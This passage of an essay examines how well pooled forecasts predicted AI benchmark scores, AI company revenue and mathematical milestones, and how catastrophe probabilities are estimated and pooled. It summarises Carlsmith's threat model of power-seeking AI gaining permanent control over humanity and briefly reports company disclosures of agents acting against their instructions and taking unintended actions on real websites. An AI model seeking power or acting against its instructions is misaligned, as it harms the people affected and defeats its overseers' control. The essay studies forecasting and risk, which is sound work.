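| OSWorld | simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |

Three benchmarks have two starting scores because OpenAI's o3 model raised the record while people were still answering.

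The pooled forecast beat the ignorance baseline of no change on all five benchmarks. On OSWorld it missed by about 13 points, while the baseline missed by 48. The margin was thin only on SWE-bench Verified, where the forecast missed by 7 points and the baseline, the score after o3, missed by 9. A trend line would have been a tougher baseline, but some of the benchmarks had too little history to fit one reliably. FrontierMath, for example, was about a month old when o3 raised its record from 2% to around 25%.

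That jump helps explain why the FrontierMath forecast was nearly exact. People who answered before the o3 result had a median around 30% too low, and those who answered after it had a median around 10% too high. Much of this error cancelled out in the pooled forecast, but a different mix of early and late answers would have moved it away from 40%. Still, the crowd did better than at least one specialist, who wrote Epoch AI's analysis and had predicted in May 2025 that the score would clearly exceed 50%.

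On Cybench, some forecasters ignored the existing trend and said only that the tasks looked hard. Many also reasoned that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because such scores invite scrutiny. This theory was plausible but turned out to be wrong, and everyone who relied on it erred in the same direction. On OSWorld, the cautious forecasters thought the tasks required skill with images, which language models often lack. A model can do much of the test without looking at the screen, though few people seem to have known this at the time.

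OSWorld also shows that a measured outcome can be uncertain. Epoch AI first recorded a final score of 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the crowd's error. The benchmark's makers had meanwhile changed most of its tasks.

Forecasters could add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, with an average of 81%. The British COVID-19 experts' 75% ranges for deaths contained the outcome only 36% of the time. But only about a third of the people who answered each benchmark question gave a valid range, and they may have been the more careful forecasters.

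The crowd did much worse on revenue. It expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue, and they reached $30.4 billion. Some of the error came from the questionnaire, which gave a partly outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. But the crowd also underestimated growth. Its median forecast implied that revenue would grow to 3.4 times its starting level, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct figure. As with the flu figures in the American COVID-19 survey, averaging could not remove the effect of the outdated number.

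### A record that jumped

A measured series can also jump without warning. In August 2021, the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set up a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June of each of the next four years. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported the first results.

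When the contest began, the best score on MATH, a benchmark the XPT later used, was 6.9%. The pooled forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, but the actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU, the forecast was 57.1% and the actual score was about 68%. Both scores were in the far tails of the pooled distributions, so the forecast ranges, unlike those of the American COVID-19 pools, gave readers almost no warning of them.

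Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution people could enter, which explains part of the failure. Forecasters without that limit also predicted scores that were too low. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 to predict the 2026 MATH score. The 2022 score was already around the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026.

The makers of a model called Minerva published its record score on MATH on the day the question closed. Had they published it a day later, the best score at closing would still have been about 7%, and the same forecast would have been 6 points too high instead of 38 points too low. No single number could describe this series well, because its next value was either close to the last one or far above it. The forecasters' mistake was to give the jump almost no chance. A commenter on Steinhardt's post suggested a reference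 class that could have helped, namely other benchmarks in the year after publication. The best score on one of them, Lambada, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

*AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) found that forecasts for June 2023 were better. The MATH record was then 69.6%. The outcomes fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's own forecasts for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. The Metaculus crowd made similar forecasts and did slightly better. Hypermind's crowd did well on MATH but was again far too low on MMLU, with a median of 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two published methods should give about 74%.

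Steinhardt also compared these crowds with the participants in the XPT, and ranked Metaculus above the XPT's AI experts and the experts above its superforecasters. The comparison is shaky because the XPT had asked about 2024, which hadn't arrived, so Steinhardt used the newest Metaculus forecast in place of the outcome, which may have favored Metaculus. The superforecasters did make one clear mistake, though. In the tournament's first round, around July 2022, they gave only a 5% chance that the MATH record would exceed 55% in 2024, although Minerva had just reached 50%. The record passed 55% within a year. They may have run out of time or missed the Minerva result, which was public.

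Some relevant knowledge was not public. A commenter who had taken part in both the Hypermind contest and the XPT reported skipping the MMLU questions because they had learned the score of OpenAI's GPT-4 many months before its release. This commenter was probably the best-informed person in either crowd on those questions. Other commenters argued over whether people with such knowledge should bet. As long as confidentiality keeps them out, crowd forecasts of next year's AI scores will exclude some of the people who have already seen the models.

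### Forecasts for 2026

Forecasters had a chance to correct themselves after those surprises when the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, started a new panel in June 2025. It included 339 experts, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, so they put some thought into their answers. The writer Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel that August, later scored the forecasts of the previous 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

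| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Forecast value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

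All three rows concern measured series, so a visible record was not enough to make the pooled forecast good. The FrontierMath forecasts are especially hard to reconcile. AI Digest's crowd had expected a score of 40% by the end of 2025, but most of the expert panel, answering months later and with more data, expected less than 32% by the end of 2026.

The most likely reason is that the crowds were made up of different people. AI Digest recruited mostly through its newsletter and posts on X, and half of its forecasters expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. As a group they leaned towards expecting fast progress, which is what happened. Epoch AI's results alone would suggest that crowds forecast FrontierMath very well.

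Todd gives two reasons for having forecast too little progress. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether this would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also thought in percentage points instead of ratios. If a score has doubled from 2% to 4%, steady progress on a logarithmic scale means the next score is 8%, not 6%. Any forecaster who extends a chart of low scores in a straight line will make the same mistake and also forecast too little progress.

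A more recent survey suggests that the panel was still underestimating AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers forecasts made between 20 April and 11 May. One question was about the time horizon measured by the evaluation group METR, the length of software task (in hours of skilled human work) that an AI system completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

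An increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months. Todd's forecast of 6 hours means doubling about every four months. The choice between these growth rates affects the forecast far more than random errors in a few hundred people's answers could, and averaging those answers doesn't settle which rate is right.

### Abilities that nobody had measured

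The Millennium Prize Problems are seven questions in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize. Mathematicians had solved one of them by 2025. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, cited by Todd, the median estimate was that AI would first solve an open problem of this kind in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution found by AI to the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. Formal validation could take several years.

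The expert panel had answered a similar question in August and September 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the 277 experts' median probability that AI would solve or substantially help solve such a problem was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

A simple base rate would have given about the same figure for 2030. One problem had been solved in the 25 years since the prizes were announced. At that rate, the chance of at least one more solution in five years is 1 − e^(−5/25), or 18%, whether people or machines find it. But the problems are much older than the prizes. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, put their average age at roughly a century. At one solution in about 700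 problem-years, the chance of solving any of the remaining six in the next five years is only 4%. Neither calculation includes anything about AI, which was the subject of the question.

Some panellists had better evidence. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the company was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Panellists who gave high probabilities often cited this statement, while those who gave low ones mostly didn't mention it or distrusted company announcements. It was the biggest influence on Mayland, who gave 40% for 2030 and suggested that people who had never seen the statement would naturally answer differently. The expert median stayed at 20%, much as the few mavens in Rilling's crowd barely move its mean towards what they know. Hassabis's estimate turned out to be about right, though OpenAI published the solution.

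Such people are hard to identify beforehand. Hassabis had inside knowledge, but as the head of an AI company he also had reasons to sound optimistic. Todd names Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt as one of the few who foresaw the wave of AI results in mathematics, a forecast the AI critic Gary Marcus had called "pure fantasy". As with the 2008 crisis, nobody lists the people whose predictions failed.

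The wording of a question can matter as much as knowledge of AI. The panel's question counted a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, had accepted its solution. The institute waits at least two years after publication, so a solution from September 2026 cannot count before September 2028, and the question about 2027 will resolve as "no". Mayland had read the rules and gave 2%. That forecast will score better than the panel's 10%, and far better than the forecast of anyone who foresaw a solution in 2026 but missed the rule. Readers would be wrong to take the panel's figures as estimates of what AI can do.

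Forecasters gave different answers to other versions of the question. In November 2025, the Metaculus question by isinlor (2020), *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, had a forecast of 38% from 230 forecasters. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI system to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast among its 17 forecasters was December 2035.

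AI Digest's survey also included questions about whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its own models, so the company itself decided the outcomes. The crowd gave a 60% chance that the level for cybersecurity would rise, 65% for the models' ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three rose, giving an average Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than always forecasting 50%. Most of the error came from the third forecast, which was low because many people doubted that AI could give novices meaningful help. The Forecasting Research Institute had seen the same mistake in a separate study, in which most experts expected AI to cross a threshold in biology no earlier than 2030, although it had already done so in early 2025.

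These questions are few, and people tend to remember the surprising ones. If a survey asked about fifty abilities and most failed to appear, the cautious forecasters would look better.

### Counting forecasters on each side of the outcome

Once an outcome is known, a reader can check for shared error by counting how many forecasts were too low and how many too high. If the errors were only individual noise, about half would fall on each side. This check works only for quantities, because forecasts of a yes-or-no event can't fall on both sides of the outcome.

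On the 2026 questions, Todd's forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were higher than most people's and still far too low, so more than half of the forecasters, and probably a large majority, erred in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* shows that few expected fast progress in programming. Only a quarter of superforecasters predicted a LiveCodeBench Pro score of 60% or more for 2030, and the score had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

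In the 2025 survey the errors were more balanced. Five of the seven median forecasts of quantities were too low and two were too high. Seven coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 45% of the time. Two of the five low forecasts were also almost exactly right.

Errors on several questions can have the same cause, however many forecasters are pooled. A single new model can raise scores on mathematics, programming and computer use in the same week, and AI companies' revenue soon afterwards. Four forecasts that all prove too low may therefore reflect one surprise, just as the 62 missed recessions of 2008 and 2009 mostly reflected one crisis.

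Asking for ranges would help if the ranges were wide enough. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 Update*, asked readers for 90% ranges on what AI would be able to do in 2027. On a question about programming contests, their ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half could contain the answer. A linear pool would partly correct this because it keeps the disagreement between forecasters, which the median leaves out. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, disagreement between experts makes up about half of the total variation, so a linear pool would be about 1.4 times as wide as a typical expert's own distribution.

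### Forecasts that expected too much

Older records give reasons for caution about adjusting every AI forecast upwards. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined the 69 questions that had resolved by June 2023, out of 111 that Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. Overall, the Metaculus forecasts were not biased in either direction, but they underestimated scores on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out in the overall result, as they did in the XPT's questions on AI and climate technology. Forecasts that were too high also tended to be far too high.

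About 70% of the forecasts beat a baseline that treated every value in the permitted range as equally likely, though the average score was well below Metaculus's average for questions of this type. Bigger crowds were no more accurate. Each question had between 25 and 100 forecasters, and if their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of forecasters would be 1.92 for a crowd of 25 and 1.98 for a crowd of 100. Prieto notes that most of the questions came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the bias may have changed since.

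The overestimates continued in 2025. AI Digest's crowd put SWE-bench Verified 7 points too high, partly because many forecasters expected scores to quickly reach the benchmark's ceiling. It also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but the actual figure was about 0.6%. In the 2021 contest on Hypermind, the crowd had overestimated progress on a test of how well image recognition withstands deliberate tampering.

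*AI 2027*, a detailed 2025 scenario of very fast progress, was also too fast at first. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, found that the scenario's measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. Todd cites a later estimate of 70% to 90%. Todd also notes that the scenario's figure of $38 billion for the largest company's revenue in September 2026 was too low, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of around $65 billion a year.

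In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at an earlier survey in which 352 AI researchers had predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. It judged the forecasts about right overall, neither too early nor too late. The forecasters of 2025 were also right about some slower changes. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and Todd agrees there hasn't been one.

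The right correction therefore depends on the quantity being forecast. Raising forecasts of benchmark scores would have helped in most of the recent contests, but raising the forecast of public concern would have made it worse. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) suggests a similar problem beyond AI. It describes about a million resolved questions on four platforms, where pooled forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas.

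### Tournaments on milestones a year or two away

Forecasters have the least opportunity to learn from their errors on questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), because nobody can score the answers until it is too late to use the scores. AGI is roughly AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people. In the 2026 panel survey, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming that AGI arrives this century.

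Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, therefore recommend forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones 6 to 24 months ahead. The field lacks enough resolved forecasts to judge calibration, and short-term questions would supply them. There is some evidence for this approach. Forecasts in the second year of Steinhardt's contest were better than those in the first, and Todd corrected both mistakes described above by the end of 2025 and forecast more accurately afterwards.

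However, a tournament's questions supply less evidence than the same number of independent questions would. Suppose 40 questions all resolve in the same year, and the errors on any two have a correlation of 0.3 because the same new models affect them all. The formula for the effective number of forecasters, applied to questions, shows that the 40 are worth about three independent ones. Running a smaller tournament every six months for several years would teach us more than running one large one. Sarma and colleagues note that some credible forecasters expect AGI within one to four years, which would leave time for only a few rounds.

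The benchmarks may also not last long enough to judge the forecasts. Sarma and colleagues say that the best systems often come close to the maximum score on leading benchmarks within two years of release. Scores on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 94% in less than two years. If scores are near the maximum when a 24-month forecast is judged, the result can't distinguish forecasters who expected rapid progress from those who expected even more.

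Good scores on milestones would also be weak evidence of who is right about AGI. In AI Digest's survey, the difference in benchmark accuracy between people who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later was small and not statistically significant. Some people expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but still expect AGI to take decades, because they think the tests measure the wrong things. To help settle this, a tournament would have to include questions on which the two groups disagree, such as whether AI will run a real software project for several weeks without help.

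Sarma and colleagues also count it as a sign of progress that AGI dates from surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power have all moved earlier. One large survey's median moved by 13 years, to 2047, in a single year. Sarma and colleagues think the agreement between independent methods strengthens the signal, but they warn that all the methods have serious limits. The people behind these methods follow the same product releases and read many of the same papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had separate information. Economists also revised the 2008 forecasts repeatedly in one direction when they were absorbing news too slowly.

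The tournaments are still worth running, because they are cheap and would quickly show whether forecasters keep missing in the same direction. They would be most informative if organisers scored the crowd against a trend line as well as against no change, asked for whole distributions, and included abilities that no AI has yet shown. For decisions that must be made before such a record exists, Sarma and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on observations that would prompt a change of plan, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research. Like the 2009 stress test, this doesn't require a correct probability, but someone must measure how much of the research AI is doing, and the companies best placed to do so may be reluctant to share the results.

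## Judging pooled estimates of AI failures that have never happened

A crowd that underestimates next year's benchmark scores soon learns of its mistake. A forecast that AI will cause a global catastrophe by 2100 can't be checked this way, because nothing comparable has happened and the outcome is decades away. Forecasters still estimate its probability, some by counting the years that have passed without a disaster and others by splitting the disaster into steps and estimating each one. Both methods involve choices that everyone in a crowd can make the same way.

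### Counting the years without a disaster

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising each day and that, before any observations, every value of that chance is equally likely.

The same reasoning covers an event that has never happened. Call its yearly chance p. If p is right, the chance of n years in a row without the event is (1 − p)ⁿ, so each value of p gets that weight. Over all values from 0 to 1, the weights add up to 1/(n + 1), and the weighted values of p add up to 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)). Dividing the weighted total by the sum of the weights gives Laplace's rule:

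chance of the event next year = 1 / (n + 2)

To use the rule for an AI catastrophe, a forecaster must decide when to start counting. Someone who starts in 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, counts four years without a catastrophe by 2026 and gets a probability of 1/6, or 17%. Someone who starts in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field of AI, counts 70 and gets 1/72, or 1.4%. Both use the same facts, but their answers differ by a factor of 12.

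If an event hasn't happened in n years, the rule gives it a chance of m / (n + m + 1) of happening in the next m years. For the 74 years to the end of 2100, that chance is 94% if n is counted from 2022 and 51% if it is counted from 1956. Any other event that hasn't happened since 1956, such as an alien landing, would also get 51%.

A pooled forecast also depends on the year from which forecasters start counting. If a thousand forecasters all count years without a failure from 2022, they all estimate 17%, and they agree because they chose the same starting year. If half of them count from 1956 instead, the average is 9%, the same estimate someone would get by counting from 2017, a year nobody in the group chose.

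Counting from 1956 includes decades in which no computer could have caused a catastrophe, so those years are weak evidence about today's systems. Counting from 2022 leaves only four observations, so the answer depends largely on Laplace's starting assumption. Either way, the rule assumes that the yearly chance stays the same, although the systems change every year. Human extinction poses a further difficulty, because anyone able to count the years will find that it hasn't happened, however large the risk was.

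### Semi-informative priors

Before any observations, Laplace's rule gives an event a 50% chance of happening in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson (2021) objected that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. Davidson wanted a starting point for estimating when researchers would develop AGI that used some common sense but no detailed knowledge of AI.

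Epoch AI's *Grokking semi informative priors* describes the method as a series of yearly trials with a constant but unknown chance of success. The forecaster replaces Laplace's 50% with a lower first-year chance, 1/N, based on how often comparable things have happened. After n years without success, the chance for the next year is

1 / (N + n/v)

where v controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Davidson prefers values of v between 0.5 and 1. Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1.

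Applied to a catastrophe with v set to 1, the formula makes the start date much less important.

| Chance assumed for the first year | Chance next year, counting from 2022 | Chance next year, counting from 1956 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 17% | 1.4% |
| 1/100 | 0.96% | 0.59% |
| 1/300 | 0.33% | 0.27% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.10% | 0.09% |

But the answer now depends almost entirely on the chance assumed for the first year, and a bad assumption is hard to correct from the record. Seventy years without a failure lower an estimate of 1/1,000 only to 1/1,070.

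For AGI, Davidson favoured first-year chances between 1/1,000 and 1/100, after considering reference classes such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. A first-year chance of 1/300, with a start in 1956, gave a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson also tried counting trials by growth in research effort or computing power instead of by years, which multiplied the estimate by two to four. The central estimate, a weighted average of several versions, was 8%, and other plausible choices gave anything from 1% to 18%. Davidson set the weights by intuition and said other people using the same framework would get different results.

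These reference classes don't suit a catastrophe because they consist of things people were trying to achieve. A forecaster would need a class of disasters people were trying to avoid, and would have to decide whether AI is more like nuclear power, new medicines or something else. If everyone in a crowd picks the same class, their forecasts all share its flaws.

The framework also leaves out all evidence about how close AI is to the event. Davidson thought in 2021 that this made the near-term estimates too high, because the best systems were still far from AGI. As systems improve, the omission can make the estimates too low.

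### Splitting the disaster into steps

Another approach is to describe how the disaster would come about and estimate the probability of each step. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses six steps: (1) by 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that make and carry out plans; (2) there are strong incentives to build them; (3) safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use; (4) some unsafe systems seek power over people and do great damage; (5) this power-seeking grows until humanity permanently loses control; and (6) that loss is an existential catastrophe.

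Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Carlsmith gave the first four steps 65%, 80%, 40% and 65%, which multiply to about 14%, and the last two brought the total down to about 5%. A year later Carlsmith had raised the total to more than 10%.

Writing out the steps lets readers see where they disagree, but small errors in the steps' probabilities compound into a large error in their product. Six steps of 61% each multiply to about 5%, and raising each step to 68% doubles the product to about 10%.

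In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky describes a forecast that the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, for an overall chance of about 2%. After Trump had passed four, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave 74%. Trump won the nomination.

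The jump in the markets is better evidence against the 2% than the single upset. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than people thought, so the remaining stages should look easier. Yudkowsky argues that people find it hard to imagine being that surprised. They also overlook other routes to the same outcome and prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list of steps can make almost anything look unlikely.

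Commenters on Yudkowsky's post objected that the multiplication is valid if each probability is right. One who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project said its top forecasters used the method all the time. But the errors Yudkowsky lists still matter for a crowd, because forecasters who fill in the same list of steps tend to err in the same direction.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite distortion, in which listing alternative routes inflates the total estimate. If a forecaster gives each of ten independent ways for AI to cause a disaster a 5% chance, the total is about 40%. If they said 5% because they were unsure, and the right figure for each was 1%, the total should have been under 10%.

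### What months of debate did to the estimates

The XPT asked participants to combine all these kinds of reasoning as they saw fit. They answered short-run questions that have since resolved and also estimated the chance of several disasters by 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors.

| By 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert in the field |
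|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The two groups disagreed most about AI. They debated for four months, with prizes for persuading others, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war, so part of the disagreement seems to come from people's general outlooks on danger. Pooling would average those outlooks without making them better informed.

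Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more when no outcome would prove them wrong. They point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. But the same pattern would also appear if the danger really is decades away. It is harder to explain away their finding that the worried participants overestimated how worried everyone else was.

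How the question is asked may matter even more than the choice of experts. In a separate survey, the tournament's organisers asked members of the public about extinction. The median was 5% among those who answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million among those who answered in odds after seeing examples of very rare events. With enough respondents, either median would look precise, and readers couldn't tell from the answers that the format had largely determined it. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute expects the effect to be smaller among experts and superforecasters, but the tournament didn't test this.

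The Forecasting Research Institute then tried a more intensive debate. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes this "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Institute recruited 11 experts who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They read, wrote and held video calls for eight weeks in 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

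Over the course of the debate, the concerned participants' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of this small change came from the debate itself. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk.

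Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. They also agreed that AI would probably surpass people at most economically relevant mental work by 2100, with medians of 88% among the concerned and 90% among the sceptics. Over the next thousand years, the concerned gave a 40% chance to a broad set of terrible outcomes from AI and the sceptics gave 30%. But the concerned expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

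The definition of the catastrophe, which required extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, widened the gap. When the Institute asked instead about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median was 1%, about eight times their median under the original definition, and the concerned group's median was 32%.

### Pooling 20% and 0.12%

Averaging these two camps' forecasts gives about 10%, while the geometric mean of their odds, the square root of 0.25 × 0.0012, gives only 1.7%.

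The ordinary average is right for someone who thinks that one camp has the correct probability and that each is equally likely to be right. The geometric mean makes more sense if one camp's estimate is too high and the other's is too low by a similar factor. The median doesn't help when the two camps are equal in size. If their estimates don't overlap, it falls in the gap between them, and one more sceptic would move it to the sceptics' highest estimate.

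No data can settle the choice, because researchers compare pooling rules by scoring them on many resolved questions, and there are no similar resolved questions here. Even reaching 2100 without a catastrophe would barely favour the 1.7% estimate over the 10% one, just as 25 years without nuclear war barely favoured the lower nuclear forecasts.

The pooled estimate also depends on whom the organisers invite. If 80 sceptics and 20 concerned participants each gave their camp's median, the average would be 4.1% and the geometric mean of odds would give 0.35%. The Institute recruited equal numbers to study the disagreement, so the equal weights behind the 10% and 1.7% are not evidence of which camp is more likely to be right.

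### When a mistake is likelier than the event

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer a way to examine the lowest estimates. Suppose a report argues that a catastrophe has a one in a billion chance. That is the chance if the argument is sound. The overall probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed and, if it is, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The total is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

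It is generous to assume that an argument has only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the top ones do, and a study that found errors in about 11% of statistical results sampled from two leading journals. So a probability estimate far below these rates is weak evidence of how likely the event is, because the chance that the argument behind it is flawed is much larger than the estimate itself. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a physicist who put the chance that a particle collider would create a dangerous black hole below 10⁻⁴⁰, although the chance that someone had made a mistake in the physics was far larger.

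The same arithmetic affects the sceptics much more than the concerned camp. If the sceptics' reasoning has a 5% chance of being unsound, and the risk would be 10% in that case, their estimate rises from 0.12% to 0.61%, about five times as high. If the concerned camp's reasoning has a 5% chance of being unsound, and the risk would be zero in that case, their estimate falls only from 20% to 19%.

Adding forecasters who all rely on the same argument doesn't reduce the chance that it is flawed, but adding independent arguments reduces the chance that all of them are. If two independent arguments for a low risk each have a 5% chance of being unsound, there is a 0.25% chance that both are. Some superforecasters in the XPT thought AGI might be far away, and others thought that killing nearly everyone would be extremely difficult because people live in so many remote places. Forecasts of AGI have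 since moved earlier, which weakens the first argument, and the second doesn't apply to a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity.

The formula's weakness is P(X | not A), the risk if the argument fails. Nobody has data on that risk either, and the 10% above is only an assumption. If it were 1%, the sceptics' figure would rise only from 0.12% to 0.16%.

### The first incident counts

AI companies have begun to publish records of smaller failures. Fortune (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...*, reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour, most from May or June, by its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). Anthropic (2026), in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, with what it called minimal impact.

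According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days since January 2026. From 1 January 2027, New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report within 72 hours.

These cases show that agents sometimes act against their instructions outside deliberately artificial tests, so forecasters can no longer treat the chance of that as negligible. Once companies have reported incidents in the same way for a few years, forecasters will also be able to use the counts for regular questions that resolve quickly, such as how many incident reports a state will receive next year. A crowd could then learn whether it tends to guess too low.

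A base rate needs a denominator as well as a count. Nineteen cases in a million agent tasks would be a hundred times the rate of nineteen cases in a hundred million. The count also depends on how hard companies look and how much they publish, so the most open company can look the most dangerous. Confirmed COVID-19 cases also rose with testing, and reported incidents will probably rise when New York's law takes effect, even if the agents behave no worse.

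Recent months are hard to interpret too. Few cases from late summer may mean that the agents improved, or that the companies hadn't yet found or published the newer cases. Small counts also vary by chance. If cases were independent and the true rate stayed the same, a period with 19 cases could easily be followed by one with 11 or 28.

Estimating the chance of a disaster from such counts requires knowing what fraction of minor incidents would grow into one, which nobody has measured. Suppose there are 100 minor incidents a year. The yearly chance of a disaster is about 10% if one in a thousand would grow into a disaster, but 0.01% if one in a million would. Observing 100 incidents without a disaster rules out little, since there would be about a 5% chance of that even if the fraction were 3%. A disaster might also arise in a different way from the minor incidents, in which case counting them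 would not help estimate its chance.

### Ranges, conditional questions and warning signs

Forecasts can also be reported as a range, such as 0.12% to 20%, instead of a single pooled number. A range shows the disagreement, and for some decisions it is enough. Suppose an AI disaster would cost $10 trillion and a safeguard would halve its probability. The safeguard is worth buying if it costs less than half the probability times $10 trillion, which is $6 billion at 0.12% and $1 trillion at 20%. The range therefore settles the decision unless the safeguard costs between $6 billion and $1 trillion.

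| Cost of the safeguard | Worth buying above | At 0.12% | At 1.7% | At 10% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.02% | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| $10 billion | 0.2% | no | yes | yes | yes |
| $200 billion | 4% | no | no | yes | yes |

The cheapest safeguard is worth buying whether the reader pools the forecasts with the ordinary average or the geometric mean of odds, but for the most expensive one the answer depends on which method the reader uses. Some sceptics in the adversarial collaboration made a similar point about their own low figures. One saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die, since both were far too high.

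If the range straddles the threshold, it doesn't settle the decision. A government could act on the top of the range, but that means using 20% as its estimate. The ends of a range also depend on who took part as much as the average does, so a more alarmed group of experts would push the top higher.

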